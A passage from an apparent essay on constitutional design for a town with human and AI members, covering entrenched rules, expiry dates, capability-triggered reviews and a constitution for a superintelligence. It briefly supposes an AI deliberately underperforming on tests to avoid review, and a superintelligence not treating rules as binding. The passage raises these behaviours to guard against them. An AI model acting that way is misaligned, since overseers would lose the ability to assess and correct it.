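so entrenching is better only if r is above one half. If the chance of a mistake is 40%, leaving the rule open is better whatever r is. This suggests entrenching a few rules that are almost certainly right and that stronger members might want to abolish, such as a guarantee of winter heating. Rules about how AI members vote are more likely to contain mistakes, and the town should leave them easier to change. The calculation assumes that entrenchment works and that nobody replaces an abolished rule with something worse.

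Amendment rules can reflect this difference. Weakening the heating guarantee could require the consent of both groups, while an ordinary majority could change the archive's opening hours. The amendment rule needs the same protection as the guarantee, because otherwise members could lower the number of votes required and then repeal the guarantee.

**Expiry dates** force members to reconsider a rule. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, since by then most of the adults who had accepted it would be dead. James Madison replied that regular expiry would cause instability and deprive laws of the respect that comes with age. In a mixed society, expiry favours whoever is stronger when the date arrives. If the heating guarantee lapses in ten years, the AI members can demand large concessions for renewing it. Protections for the weaker side should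 therefore continue unless both sides agree to end them. A temporary restriction on AI members, such as a ban on owning land, could lapse unless the council renewed it and gave its reasons, as long as the residents could still enforce the other rules.

**Reviews triggered by capability** suit fast and uneven progress better than fixed dates. A review every ten years would come far too late if AI members doubled their abilities in a single year. But triggers need a measure, and perplexity shows how hard it is to find a good one. An AI that wanted to avoid a review could deliberately do badly on tests. The town could instead base triggers on what humans can still do. For example, a review could start if the inspectors caught fewer than a third of planted breaches, or if the residents failed to run the power station on their annual day in charge. AI members would receive no new powers until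 the review ended.

Some writers want to draft a constitution for a superintelligence to follow. The drafters would know very little about the AI or its circumstances, which is a reason to keep the text short and general. But general principles, like unwritten norms, favour whoever is best at interpreting them, which would probably be the superintelligence. Detailed rules would reduce this advantage but could preserve the drafters' mistakes.

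The drafters would also have to decide whether to give human interests permanent priority. That might protect the town's residents, but it would be unjust to later AI members if they turned out to be persons with equal claims. A more defensible text would guarantee humans a minimum, such as heating, land and a share of the power station, and leave the standing of AI members open to revision. A superintelligence might still not treat the constitution as binding unless its developers had successfully trained it to follow the text or others could still enforce it.
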